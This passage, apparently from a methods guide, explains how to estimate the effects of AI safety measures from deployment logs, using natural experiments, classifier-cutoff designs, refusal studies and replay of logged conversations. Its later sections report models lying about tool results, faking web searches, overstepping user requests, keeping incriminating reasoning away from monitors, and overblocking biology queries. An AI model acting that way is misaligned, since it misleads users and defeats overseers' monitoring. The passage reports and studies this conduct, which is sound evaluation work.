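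Fang and colleagues didn't randomise how much people used the chatbot. People who used it more ended the study lonelier and more dependent on it, but people who socialised less at the start also tended to use it more. Across all groups, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks. Because every participant had a chatbot, the researchers can't rule out that holidays or the season caused the change.

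A trial of this size also can't measure rare harms. With about 327 people per mode, a harm that affects 0.15% of users would appear about once in every two groups. Phang and colleagues found that a small number of heavy users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations on the platform. A larger trial could oversample these users and weight them back to their true share, as in stratified sampling. But an assigned mode could also do these users the most harm, so the researchers would need a way to notice distress early and release a participant from the assignment.

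## Use natural experiments when nothing was randomised

A holdout only works if the lab sets it up before launching the change. When a safeguard has already reached everyone, or when withholding it would be wrong, the lab can look for a natural experiment, in which a launch date, a threshold or an accident gave the safeguard to some conversations but not to similar ones. Instead of random assignment, each of the four designs below relies on an assumption that the data can disprove but can't prove.

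| Design | Assumption | Check | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after | Nothing else that affects the outcome changed at the same time | Dated list of changes; an outcome the change shouldn't affect | The lab changed several things at once |
| Staggered rollout | Places with and without the change would otherwise have followed parallel trends | Compare their trends before the launch | A local event affects only one group |
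| Cutoff in a classifier score | Only the treatment changes abruptly at the cutoff | Count cases on each side and compare their earlier behaviour | Users, or the treatment itself, move scores across the cutoff |
| Chance variation in output | For matching prompts, only chance decides the response | Match more closely, and across different users | The prompts or users differ in ways the log doesn't contain |

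### Before and after: OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* reported that ChatGPT responses that fell short of the company's guidelines in conversations about mental health had become 65% to 80% less common. The baseline was the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August.

| Topic | Fall in poor responses in real traffic | What OpenAI credits |
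|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | The latest GPT-5 update |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | The improved model and "additional safeguards" |
| Emotional reliance on AI | About 80% | The latest update |

OpenAI published the percentage falls but not the underlying rates, so a 65% fall could be from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%.

Several other things changed between the baseline and the announcement. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), and from a post by ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, quoted in Willison (2025).

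| Date in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|
| 2 September | OpenAI announces that it will soon route conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, and that parental controls will follow within a month |
| 12 September | New version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models' behaviour, with a different style of refusal |
| Late September | OpenAI tests a router that moves individual sensitive messages to a reasoning model or a specially designed GPT-5 |
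| 3 October | New version of GPT-5 Instant, the default model; the router starts sending sensitive conversations to it instead of to reasoning models |
| 27 October | The Model Spec gains guidance on delusions, mania and emotional reliance; OpenAI publishes the figures |

OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks.

The new model and the new routing rule both launched on 3 October, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects. The share of the improvement credited to each change also depends on the order in which they were made. Suppose the August model responded poorly in 20% of sensitive conversations, and both the reasoning models and the October model did so in 7%. (OpenAI said that the new GPT-5 Instant performed as well as its reasoning model on these questions.) If the September router sent 60% of these conversations to a reasoning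 model, it would have lowered the overall rate to 12.2% (0.6 × 7% + 0.4 × 20%). The October model would then have lowered it to 7%, for a total fall of 65%, but 7.8 of the 13 percentage points would have come before the new model launched. Without the router, the new model would have produced the whole fall.

The conversations may have changed too. OpenAI moved sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, so GPT-5's traffic in October probably included people who had chosen GPT-4o in August. Sensitive conversations are also rare and hard to detect. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% contain signs of suicidal thoughts, and it warns that small differences in measurement can change these numbers a lot. In the announcement, OpenAI doesn't mention a control group or say whether graders applied the same definition of a poor response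 to both periods.

OpenAI's test sets provide better evidence about the model alone, because both versions answered the same prompts. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the share of acceptable responses rose from 27.3% to 92.6% on mental-health prompts (90% fewer failures) and from 80.5% to 89.0% on requests for self-harm instructions (44% fewer). But OpenAI built the mental-health test around cases its existing models handled badly, which favours any new model. A model that was no better overall but failed on different prompts would also score higher.

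*What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) distinguishes the effect of deploying one system instead of another from the effect of a single feature. OpenAI's traffic figures are evidence of the first effect. If the grading was consistent, they support the claim that ChatGPT as a whole handled these conversations better in October than in mid-August. For two of the three topics, OpenAI credits the whole fall to the model update, which the figures don't justify.

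#### Making the comparison stronger

Before-and-after comparisons can also mislead when a lab acts because of a bad month. A random sample of 20,000 conversations from the invented service contains about 43 harmful ones in a typical month, but an unlucky month might have 56. If the lab responds with a new safeguard, the count will probably return to about 43 even if the safeguard does nothing, which would look like a 23% improvement.

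Reversing a change gives the lab a second comparison. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model after less than a week because automated monitors had detected more flagged content. If the flags fell again after the withdrawal, the model was probably the cause, because an unrelated trend would be unlikely to reverse on the same day.

A lab can also add a comparison group. *Generative AI and Two-Tiered Online Mental Health Communities* (2026) examines how the launch of an AI agent on a Chinese mental-health platform affected the activity of the platform's counsellors. It compares them with counsellors on another platform that launched no AI in that period, which helps account for events that affected both platforms. It also compares their activity with their own in the same months of the previous year, which helps account for seasonal patterns.

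### Staggered rollouts

Difference in differences compares one group's change over time with another's. A lab could use it if it added a warning to answers about drug doses in one region in March and in a second region in June.

| Region | Harm rate in February | Harm rate in April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (warning since March) | 0.40% | 0.28% | −0.12 points |
| Second (no warning yet) | 0.20% | 0.18% | −0.02 points |

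The second region's fall is an estimate of what would have happened in the first region without the warning. Subtracting it from the first region's change leaves an effect of −0.10 points. This relies on parallel trends, which *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) defines as the assumption that both groups would have followed similar paths on average without the change.

Whether trends are parallel depends on the scale. The second region's rate fell by a tenth. If the first region's rate would have fallen by the same proportion without the warning, it would have reached 0.36%, and the warning's effect is −0.08 points instead of −0.10. The analyst should choose a scale before seeing the results, or report both. On either scale, the warning had no effect only if the first region's rate would have fallen by 0.12 points without it, six times as many points as the second region's rate fell.

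*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) used this design to study an AI writing tool on Change.org. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access in October 2023, eleven weeks before users in Australia. The tool made the median petition about 54 words (49%) longer and made petitions more alike. The share of petitions that received a comment within 30 days changed by −2.5 percentage points (95% interval −6.4 to +1.3). The study found no sign that the tool helped petitions succeed, though it can't rule out a small benefit.

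Trends in the four countries were parallel before the launch, and the results held when the researchers added New Zealand and India to the comparison. This check matters because anything unusual in a single comparison country can distort the estimate. Australia, for example, held a national referendum on 14 October 2023, early in the eleven weeks.

The researchers had to discard the data from the 26 weeks before the full launch, when Change.org was running A/B tests, because they didn't know which users had the tool. A record of who had access could have made those weeks the study's best evidence.

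#### When the comparison group already has the feature

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* explains that the standard regression can be biased when a feature launches in different regions on several dates and its effect changes over time. The bias comes from using regions that already have the feature as a comparison. Suppose a warning lowers the harm rate by 0.02 points in its first month and by 0.06 points in its second. One region gets it in March and another in April. Between March and April, the rate falls by 0.04 points in the first region and by 0.02 in the second. An analyst who uses the first region as the comparison will conclude that the warning raised the harm rate by 0.02 points, although it lowered the rate in both regions.

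The remedy is to compare each region only with regions that never get the feature or don't have it yet. These two comparisons need different versions of the parallel-trends assumption, so *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (2025) treats them separately. According to *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025), some versions of the assumption can be partly tested when launch dates differ, but parallel trends can't be tested when the change happens everywhere at once.

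AI labs sometimes stagger rollouts without planning an experiment. For example, Amazon Bedrock's customers were due to get Fable 5's retrained biology classifier later than Anthropic's own users. In the meantime, they could have served as a comparison group, provided the two groups' requests had been following similar trends.

### Cutoffs in a classifier score

Many safeguards act when a classifier's score passes a fixed cutoff. Cases just above the cutoff are nearly the same as cases just below it, so a sudden jump in outcomes at that point is probably due to the safeguard. This comparison is called regression discontinuity.

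*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) used a regression discontinuity design to study Facebook. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. If the score passed one cutoff, Facebook hid the comment from anyone who hadn't chosen to see all comments. If it passed a higher cutoff, Facebook deleted the comment and warned its author. The data covered 412 million public comments that 1.3 million adult US users wrote in English between June and August 2022. For each thread and each user, the researchers found the first comment that scored within 0.05 of a cutoff and counted what happened afterwards.

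The score didn't fully determine the treatment. Facebook might delete a comment below the cutoff after a user reported it, and other systems could keep one above the cutoff from being deleted. The researchers therefore used a "fuzzy" version of the design:

effect at the cutoff = jump in the average outcome / jump in the share of cases treated

Suppose overrides in the invented service mean that model B answers 10% of conversations just below the router's cutoff and 90% just above it. If the harm rate is 1.9% just below and 1.1% just above, the effect of B is −0.8 percentage points divided by 0.8 (the difference in B's share of conversations), or −1 point. This estimate applies to conversations near the cutoff whose model depends on which side they fall on.

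#### What deletion did, and where the effect vanished

The table gives the estimated effects of deleting a comment. "Not clear" means that the 95% interval included zero.

| Group | Later comments that Facebook hid or deleted | All later comments |
|---|---|---|
| Threads with 20 or fewer comments | −0.95 | −13.2 |
| Threads with more than 20 comments | Not clear | Not clear |
| First-time offenders, next 7 days | −0.12 | −4.6 |
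| First-time offenders, next 28 days | −0.19 | Not clear |
| Repeat offenders, next 28 days | −0.28 | Not clear |

These effects are large relative to the average of 1.5 later comments that Facebook hid or deleted in short threads just below the cutoff. Deletion reduced the number of these comments almost as much (by 0.88) when the researchers left out the original author's comments, so it also changed how other people behaved.

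First-time offenders just below the cutoff averaged 13 comments in the next week, of which 0.23 broke the rules. Deletion therefore cut their rule-breaking by about half and their commenting by about a third, so part of the improvement came from people writing less. Over 28 days, the effect on commenting was no longer clear, but the reduction in rule-breaking remained.

In longer threads the estimates were very imprecise, with an interval from 3.0 fewer to 7.6 more hidden or deleted comments, so deletion might still have had a sizeable effect there. Hiding a comment had no significant effect on any group. Because Facebook was already hiding comments just below the deletion cutoff, the deletion estimates compare deleting a comment with hiding it, not with leaving it up.

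The researchers made three checks. Scores didn't pile up on one side of either cutoff, as they might if users reworded comments to stay below it. Comments and interventions from before the treatment showed no jump at the cutoffs. Small changes in the range of scores around the cutoffs barely affected the results.

However, the measure of rule-breaking itself comes from deployment data. It counts only the later comments that Facebook hid or deleted, so a user who learned to disguise threats would look the same as one who stopped making them. To tell these users apart, Facebook would need to grade a random sample of later comments, including those its systems didn't act on.

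#### Why the result may not hold far from the cutoff

A regression discontinuity measures the effect only on borderline cases. Someone whose comment barely crosses the deletion cutoff may have lost their temper, and a warning may be enough to stop them. People who write unmistakable threats may react differently, but Facebook deletes nearly all such comments, so few similar ones stay up for comparison. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say that hiding might have a stronger effect at another cutoff.

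The same mistake could badly distort a lab's estimate of a router's benefit. Suppose the invented service's router sends 90,000 sensitive conversations above its cutoff to B. Near the cutoff, A's harm rate is 2% and B's is 1%. A lab that applied this one-point difference to all 90,000 would conclude that the router prevents 900 harmful responses. If A's average harm rate above the cutoff is 4% and B's is 1%, the true number is 2,700. The design is most useful for deciding whether to move the cutoff slightly. X publishes a user's note if it scores above 0.4, and *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) uses that cutoff to study whether publication keeps the writer active. Its answer applies to notes that only just pass or fail.

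#### When treatment changes the score

Suppose a classifier scores every message in a conversation, and B takes over from A once a score passes the cutoff. The conversation's highest score shows whether B ever took over, but B can also affect that score. If a conversation crosses the cutoff early, B may calm the user and keep later scores low. The highest score then ends up just above the cutoff, although it would have been much higher with A. The group just below the cutoff contains no conversations like this, so the group just above would have had worse outcomes even without B. Comparing the two groups can therefore hide B's benefit.

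In *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, Hait (2026) calculates this bias for hospital alerts. In one example, treatment that lowers patients' risk by four percentage points appears to raise it by one. The usual check for a pile-up of scores finds nothing, because treatment raises some patients' later scores and lowers others', and these changes cancel out in the count. Using the first score helps if early and late treatment have the same effect, but looking at a narrower range of scores doesn't.

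### Chance variation in the model's output

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. In one chat log, ten conversations opened with the same request for a cartoon episode, and GPT-4 Turbo refused in nine of them. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) used this variation to estimate how a refusal affects whether people continue a conversation. Accidents can provide similar variation, as when a bug at Anthropic sent some Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers.

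The estimand is

τ = E[Y(refused) − Y(answered) | the model refused]

where Y is 1 if the user sends another message after the model's first response and 0 otherwise. It is the average effect of a refusal on the conversations that the model actually refused, not on all conversations. Kireyev included only opening prompts to which OpenAI's moderation classifier gave a risk score above 0.01, since refusals are concentrated there.

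To compare like with like, Kireyev converted each opening prompt into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that puts texts with similar meanings close together. He then made four estimates:

- **Matching on risk:** pair each refused conversation with an answered one that has a similar risk score.
- **Matching on text and risk:** pair conversations that also have similar embeddings.
- **Doubly robust:** use every conversation, and predict both the chance of refusal and the chance that the user continues from the prompt and its risk score.
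- **Trimmed:** do the same, but leave out prompts with less than a 10% or more than a 90% chance of refusal.

The doubly robust estimate is the main one. All four estimates assume that the prompt and its risk score capture everything that affects both refusal and continuation, so agreement among the estimates can't confirm that assumption.

#### Results for 15 models

Kireyev applied the method to 354,127 conversations from two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. The conversations cover 15 models, four of which appear in two sets of conversations, making 19 combinations of model and data. Thirteen combinations had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of these, a refusal significantly reduced the share of users who continued, by between 2.9 and 17.4 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The table gives some examples from WildChat.

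| Model and conversations | Effect of a refusal, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023), risky prompts | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023), risky prompts | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| GPT-4o, general traffic | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| GPT-4o, risky prompts | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, risky prompts | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, risky prompts | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

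The adjustment made a large difference for some models. For Koala-13b, users were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the adjusted effect was about 3 points and not significant. People who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner whatever response they get, so the raw comparison overstates the effect of the refusal.

The two GPT-4o results come from the same version of the model, so the effect of a refusal depends partly on who is using it. Kireyev attributes the positive estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo to persistent users. After a refusal, 41% of the follow-up messages in that group were empty. An empty message prompted the model to respond again, often with the content it had just refused. Of the follow-up messages with text, 78% repeated or escalated the request. When Kireyev paired only conversations from different users, the matched estimate fell from +7.0 to +1.9 points,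 with an interval that included zero.

#### Limits of the method

The logs come from older models, most of them from 2023 and 2024. The newest, GPT-4.1 mini, came out in April 2025. These effects may differ in size in current systems, which can switch to a fallback model or give a partial answer instead of refusing outright. A yes-or-no refusal label also suits such systems less well. Both collections came from free research sites that attracted enthusiasts and testers.

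The outcome measure also counts someone as lost if they close a refused chat and paste the same prompt into a new one, even though they never left the service. The two automated judges agreed on 89% of responses, so some of the labels are wrong. When Kireyev used only the second judge's labels, the effect for one of the seven combinations, Vicuna-13b, was no longer significant.

The method also works worst for the strictest models. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky prompts, and for nearly half of them the estimated chance of refusal was above 90%. That left too few similar conversations in which the model answered, so the estimate for this model was too imprecise to use. A lab whose safeguards almost always block certain requests will have the same problem of poor overlap.

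#### How refusals change who remains

Refusals change the mix of users in the rest of the log if they make some users leave and others try harder. Suppose 8,000 casual users and 2,000 persistent users send a borderline prompt. Among those who continue the conversation, 1% of the casual users and 5% of the persistent users later get a harmful response.

| | If the model answers the first prompt | If it refuses |
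|---|---|---|
| Casual users who continue | 3,600 | 1,600 |
| Persistent users who continue | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| All who continue | 4,800 | 3,400 |
| Later harmful responses | 96 | 106 |
| Harm rate among those who continue | 2.0% | 3.1% |

The harm rate among the users who remain rises by more than half, although each kind of user who continues faces the same risk as before. The same thing happened when low-risk users left the cautious model B. If the lab divides by all 10,000 people who started, the rate rises only from 0.96% to 1.06%. This small increase is real, because more persistent users keep trying.

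### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

A hidden cause could still explain Kireyev's results. For example, the embedding may miss signs in some prompts that the user is trying to get around the model's rules. The model might refuse these prompts more often, and the people who send them might be more or less likely to continue whether or not the model refuses. Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong such a cause would have to be to overturn the results.

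The most common measure for matched data is Rosenbaum's gamma (Γ), which limits how much the odds of treatment can differ between two cases that look the same in the data. When Γ is 1, there is no hidden bias. When Γ is 2, a hidden cause could make one conversation's odds of refusal twice those of its match. In a pair with exactly one refusal, the chance that a particular member was the refused one lies between 1/(1 + Γ) and Γ/(1 + Γ). *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies* (2026) describes the usual summary, which is the largest Γ at which the result is still statistically significant.

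Suppose a lab matches 1,000 pairs of conversations, each with one refusal and one answer. In 800 pairs, both users continue or both leave, so these pairs don't show a difference. Only the refused user leaves in 120 of the other pairs, and only the answered user leaves in the remaining 80. If refusals had no effect and there were no hidden bias, either user would be equally likely to be the one who leaves, and the refused user would leave in 120 or more of these 200 pairs only about 0.3% of the time.

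If a hidden cause shifted the chance in each pair from 50% to 54%, always towards the user who was going to leave anyway, the lab would expect 108 such pairs and would see 120 or more about 5% of the time. That shift corresponds to a Γ of about 1.17 (0.54 / 0.46), so a fairly weak hidden cause could explain the result. With a split of 160 to 40, Γ would be about 3.

A statistically significant result can be even more fragile. In an example from *Randomization Inference for Matched Pairs with Binary Outcomes* (2026), the interval for the estimated effect runs from 0.55 to 7.45 percentage points, but a Γ of about 1.03 is enough to cast doubt on the effect. A low Γ may only mean that there were few informative pairs, and it doesn't prove that a hidden cause exists.

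For six of Kireyev's 13 combinations, at least one of the two matching methods gave a Γ above 3, which he treats as strong. The highest was 6.34, for the March 2023 version of GPT-4. But a high Γ isn't always reassuring. For GPT-4o mini on general traffic, one of the six, matching on risk alone gave a loss of 13.1 points and a Γ of 4.94. Differences in prompt text explained most of that apparent effect. When Kireyev also matched on the text, the loss shrank to 1.5 points, and the doubly robust estimate was 1.0 point and not significant.

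A lab can run the same test on its own data by leaving out a recorded variable and measuring how much the estimate changes. If leaving out the user's plan or the topic changes the result as much as it did here, an unrecorded variable could plausibly do the same.

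## Replay logged conversations through another model

Replay means feeding logged conversations to another model and grading its answers, which users never see. Suppose the invented service plans to launch a third model, C. The lab can replay last month's million conversations with A and B through C. The log has no answers from C to reweight, there has been no launch to study, and a holdout would require showing C to real users first.

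Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested OpenAI's version of the method, called Deployment Simulation, by comparing its forecasts with what happened after release. It has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. For each one, keep the conversation up to and including that message (the prefix) and delete the rest.
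2. Have the new model write the next answer, in an environment as close as possible to the live product.
3. Search the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and grade the answers. The share that fails is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading prompts to the new model's real traffic and compare.

Suppose a woman asked about her father's heart medicine, the old model referred her to a pharmacist, and she asked again. If the random sample includes her second message, the new model receives both questions and the old model's reply, and writes only the next answer.

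The prefixes come from real users, so models rarely take them for tests. When classifying transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from ordinary tests.

### What the forecasts had to beat

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the "Thinking" (reasoning) versions of GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast 20 categories of harm. Eleven were forbidden content, such as hate or help with violence, and nine were misconduct by the model, such as inventing tool results. Rates are per 100,000 answers.

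Replay was compared with two other ways of predicting how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave. The first was OpenAI's usual safety test, which covered nine of the categories and used difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The second was to assume that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2.

Williams and colleagues registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered their final forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They ran the forecasts for the earlier models in retrospect. After seeing the outcomes, they found two mistakes in the rival forecasts, both of which had favoured replay, and they report the corrected results.

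### Direction, size and the overall score

The simplest forecast is whether a harm will become more or less common. There were 27 such forecasts, one for each of the nine categories covered by the difficult-prompt tests at each of three launches.

| Change in the real rate | Replay right | Difficult-prompt tests right |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Smaller | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
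| All | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

The 92% in the summary of The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* comes from the first row. Three of the tests' six misses in that row were for extremism, where the tests found no unsafe answers from any model and so couldn't predict a direction. Without extremism, replay got 9 of 10 right and the tests got 7 of 10. Only four of the 13 cases come from the blind GPT-5.4 forecast. Replay got all four right and the tests got two.

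This row also selects cases by how much the real rate changed, but before a launch a lab knows only what replay predicts. Going by the published rates, replay predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 cases. The real rate changed by at least that much in the predicted direction in seven of them, changed by less in that direction in three, and moved in the opposite direction in two. A large predicted change is a good reason to investigate, but it could still be a false alarm.

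OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of the rates were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

The preregistered comparison used a score called the negative log-likelihood. If a forecast gives a harm the probability p, and graders then find K cases in N answers, the score is

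−[K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] / N

A lower score means the outcome was less surprising under the forecast. Replay scored better than the no-change assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Some examples explain why:

| Rate per 100,000 answers | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast by replay | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
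| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

Replay predicted the tripling of lies about tools, which the no-change assumption missed completely. Its error on fabricated facts almost exactly offset that gain, because the old rate was a good forecast there and the replayed rate was far too low. Calculator hacking accounts for most of replay's remaining deficit against the no-change assumption. Rare harms such as extremism barely affect the score, even when the forecast is several times too low.

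When a rate hardly changes, the old rate is a nearly perfect prediction, so any fault in the simulation makes replay less accurate than assuming no change. Replay had a smaller error than the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. It also beat the difficult-prompt tests in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but because of the late correction, the researchers don't treat that result as confirmatory.

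### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

In calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. In a retrospective test, the automated search in step 3 found this behavior in replayed conversations, so OpenAI could have used replay to discover it before that launch. But for GPT-5.4, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Using the old rate of 11.0 as the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

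A forecast can fail because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulated environment differs from the live product. Williams and colleagues separate the two with one extra replay. They write 5.4→5.2 for GPT-5.4 answering GPT-5.2's conversations, which is the forecast, and 5.4→5.4 for GPT-5.4 answering its own. Then

forecast / real rate = (5.4→5.2 / 5.4→5.4) × (5.4→5.4 / real rate)

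In the first factor, the model and the environment stay the same and only the conversations differ. In the second, the model and the source of the conversations stay the same, so any difference comes from the environment or from chance.

Suppose the invented lab forecasts a harm rate of 0.08% for C. After launch the real rate is 0.24%, and replaying C on its own conversations gives 0.12%. The forecast was too low by a factor of 3. The change in conversations accounts for a factor of 1.5 and the environment for a factor of 2. The two errors can also cancel. A forecast of 0.24% would have matched the real rate, but only because the change in conversations made it twice too high and the environment made it half what it should have been. A single accurate forecast is therefore weak evidence that the simulation is sound.

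For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mostly from the environment, apparently including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst estimate would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that produced the replayed answers differently from the live product. They have since fixed it.

#### Checks before launch

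The full split needs the new model's real traffic, but a lab can test its environment earlier by replaying the current model's conversations through that same model. If the replayed rate differs from the known real rate, the simulation has a fault. The lab can't reliably correct the new model's forecast by the same ratio, because a fault in the environment doesn't affect every model and every harm equally. Across the nine forbidden-content categories with published figures, this correction would have improved four forecasts, worsened three and left two almost unchanged. Harassment was one of the four that improved. GPT-5.2's replayed rate was 37.6 and its real rate was 56.0, so scaling up GPT-5.4's forecast of 36.5 in proportion gives 54.4, which is much closer to the real 63.4.

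A lab can also replay recent conversations to reduce the error that comes from the conversations. The GPT-5.2 sample ended on 31 January and the GPT-5.4 check began on 12 March. Misbehaviour rates often varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, although changes to the models' instructions during those weeks may explain some of that variation.

### Selection that replay doesn't remove

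In replay, the lab decides which model answers each prefix, instead of the router. Replay can work even where weighting fails, because model A can, without harming anyone, answer sensitive conversations that the router never sent it.

The lab still has to replay the right conversations. Suppose C gives a harmful response in 0.5% of sensitive conversations and 0.05% of ordinary ones.

| Conversations replayed | Sensitive share | C's harm rate |
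|---|---|---|
| Those A answered | 1.2% | 0.055% |
| Those B answered | 50% | 0.275% |
| All | 10% | 0.095% |

Replaying only A's log makes C look much safer than it would be for the whole service. Sampling from all traffic before the router acts, or applying inverse propensity weights, corrects this.

Even with that correction, replay only estimates E_old[Y(C)], the harm rate C would have had on last month's messages. After the launch, the lab will observe E_new[Y(R_new)], with new messages, a new router and new safeguards. OpenAI's data probably include such a change. The GPT-5.2 forecast used GPT-5.1 conversations from 12 November to 9 December 2025, and the check used conversations from 11 December onwards. OpenAI also stopped automatically routing free users to reasoning models on 11 December. If the samples included routed conversations, users in the two periods reached the reasoning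 models in different ways. The error split would count that as a change in conversations, although a product decision caused it.

Refusals also affect which messages users send later. Any virologist who gave up on Fable 5 while it blocked almost all biology queries has no later questions in the log. Replaying the log through a model with a narrower filter would miss the biology questions these users would ask that model.

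The OpenAI study also left out several kinds of traffic:

| Left out | What the forecasts could miss |
|---|---|
| Temporary chats, and users who don't allow their data to improve models | Questions people consider too private to share |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and developers' traffic | Business use and other companies' apps |
| Codex | Long coding tasks with many tool calls |
| OpenAI employees | Internal use, which the paper studies separately |
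| Conversations with attached files | Bad advice about a document or a test result |
| Models other than the Thinking versions | Conversations with faster models |

The check after release had the same gaps because the researchers filtered both sets of conversations in the same way. Close agreement between forecast and outcome is therefore no evidence about people who opted out. Using the same grader for both causes a similar problem. If the grader misses nine out of ten harmful answers about self-harm, it will miss them in both replay and real traffic, so the forecast will look accurate even though both figures are far too low.

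### Long conversations and rare harms

Deployment Simulation replaces only one answer, so everything before it still reflects the old model's behaviour. Suppose 1,000 people ask a borderline question, the old model answers, and 600 of them follow up with something riskier. The new model, C, gives a harmful answer to 5% of such follow-ups, so replaying them produces 30 harmful answers. But if C would have declined the first question and only 100 people would then have followed up, it would have given only five harmful answers, so replay overstates the harm sixfold. If the old model declined and C would have answered, replay understates the harm because the log contains too few follow-ups.

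In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve OpenAI's forecasts. That may hold for average rates in ordinary chats, but it is weak evidence about harms that build up slowly. OpenAI forecast that 10.6 per 100,000 answers would encourage emotional reliance, and the real rate was 32.1, though faults in the environment could also explain that gap. Simulating several turns would also require a simulated user, and any mistakes in how it reacts would add error.

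OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The search for new kinds of misbehaviour can also miss rare ones. Researchers checked about 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4's real traffic and found no new kind. They assumed that their search would find any new kind that appeared at least ten times. One with a true rate of 0.003% would appear about 20 times on average, so it would very rarely appear fewer than ten times. However, the evidence that the search is that sensitive comes from one fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking.

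### Replay when the model uses tools

An AI agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each result depends on files and services that have changed since the conversation was logged. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the damage the lab wants to predict. OpenAI instead has a second language model simulate the tool results.

Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. They gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. A judge then saw a real and a simulated version of each task and had to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The sample included only tasks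 for which OpenAI had the full state of the code, and these tasks may be tidier than the rest.

OpenAI now reports replay results at launch, and they don't always favour the new model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what users had asked in more cases than GPT-5.5, though the absolute number was low.

The results for the next model were better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each completed the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor looked for serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times. OpenAI says replay avoids the confounding that affects monitoring of real usage. This is true of confounding from the choice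 of tasks, and a gap of 39 flags is too large to be chance.

The monitor is a weaker part of the comparison because it relied on the models' written reasoning to detect misbehaviour, and the same document reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's, the true totals would be about 91 for Sol and 85 for Astra. OpenAI's other tests also favour Astra, so it probably does misbehave less, but how much less is uncertain.

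In 9.6% of the replayed tasks, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% for the mix of models that had done the original work. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which Astra or Sol mentioned this, Astra had 57% fewer serious flags instead of 53%. This is reassuring, but the exclusion depends on what the models wrote, so the remaining tasks may not represent the whole set. OpenAI advises using the result as evidence about internal use, not as a direct measure of safety for outside users.

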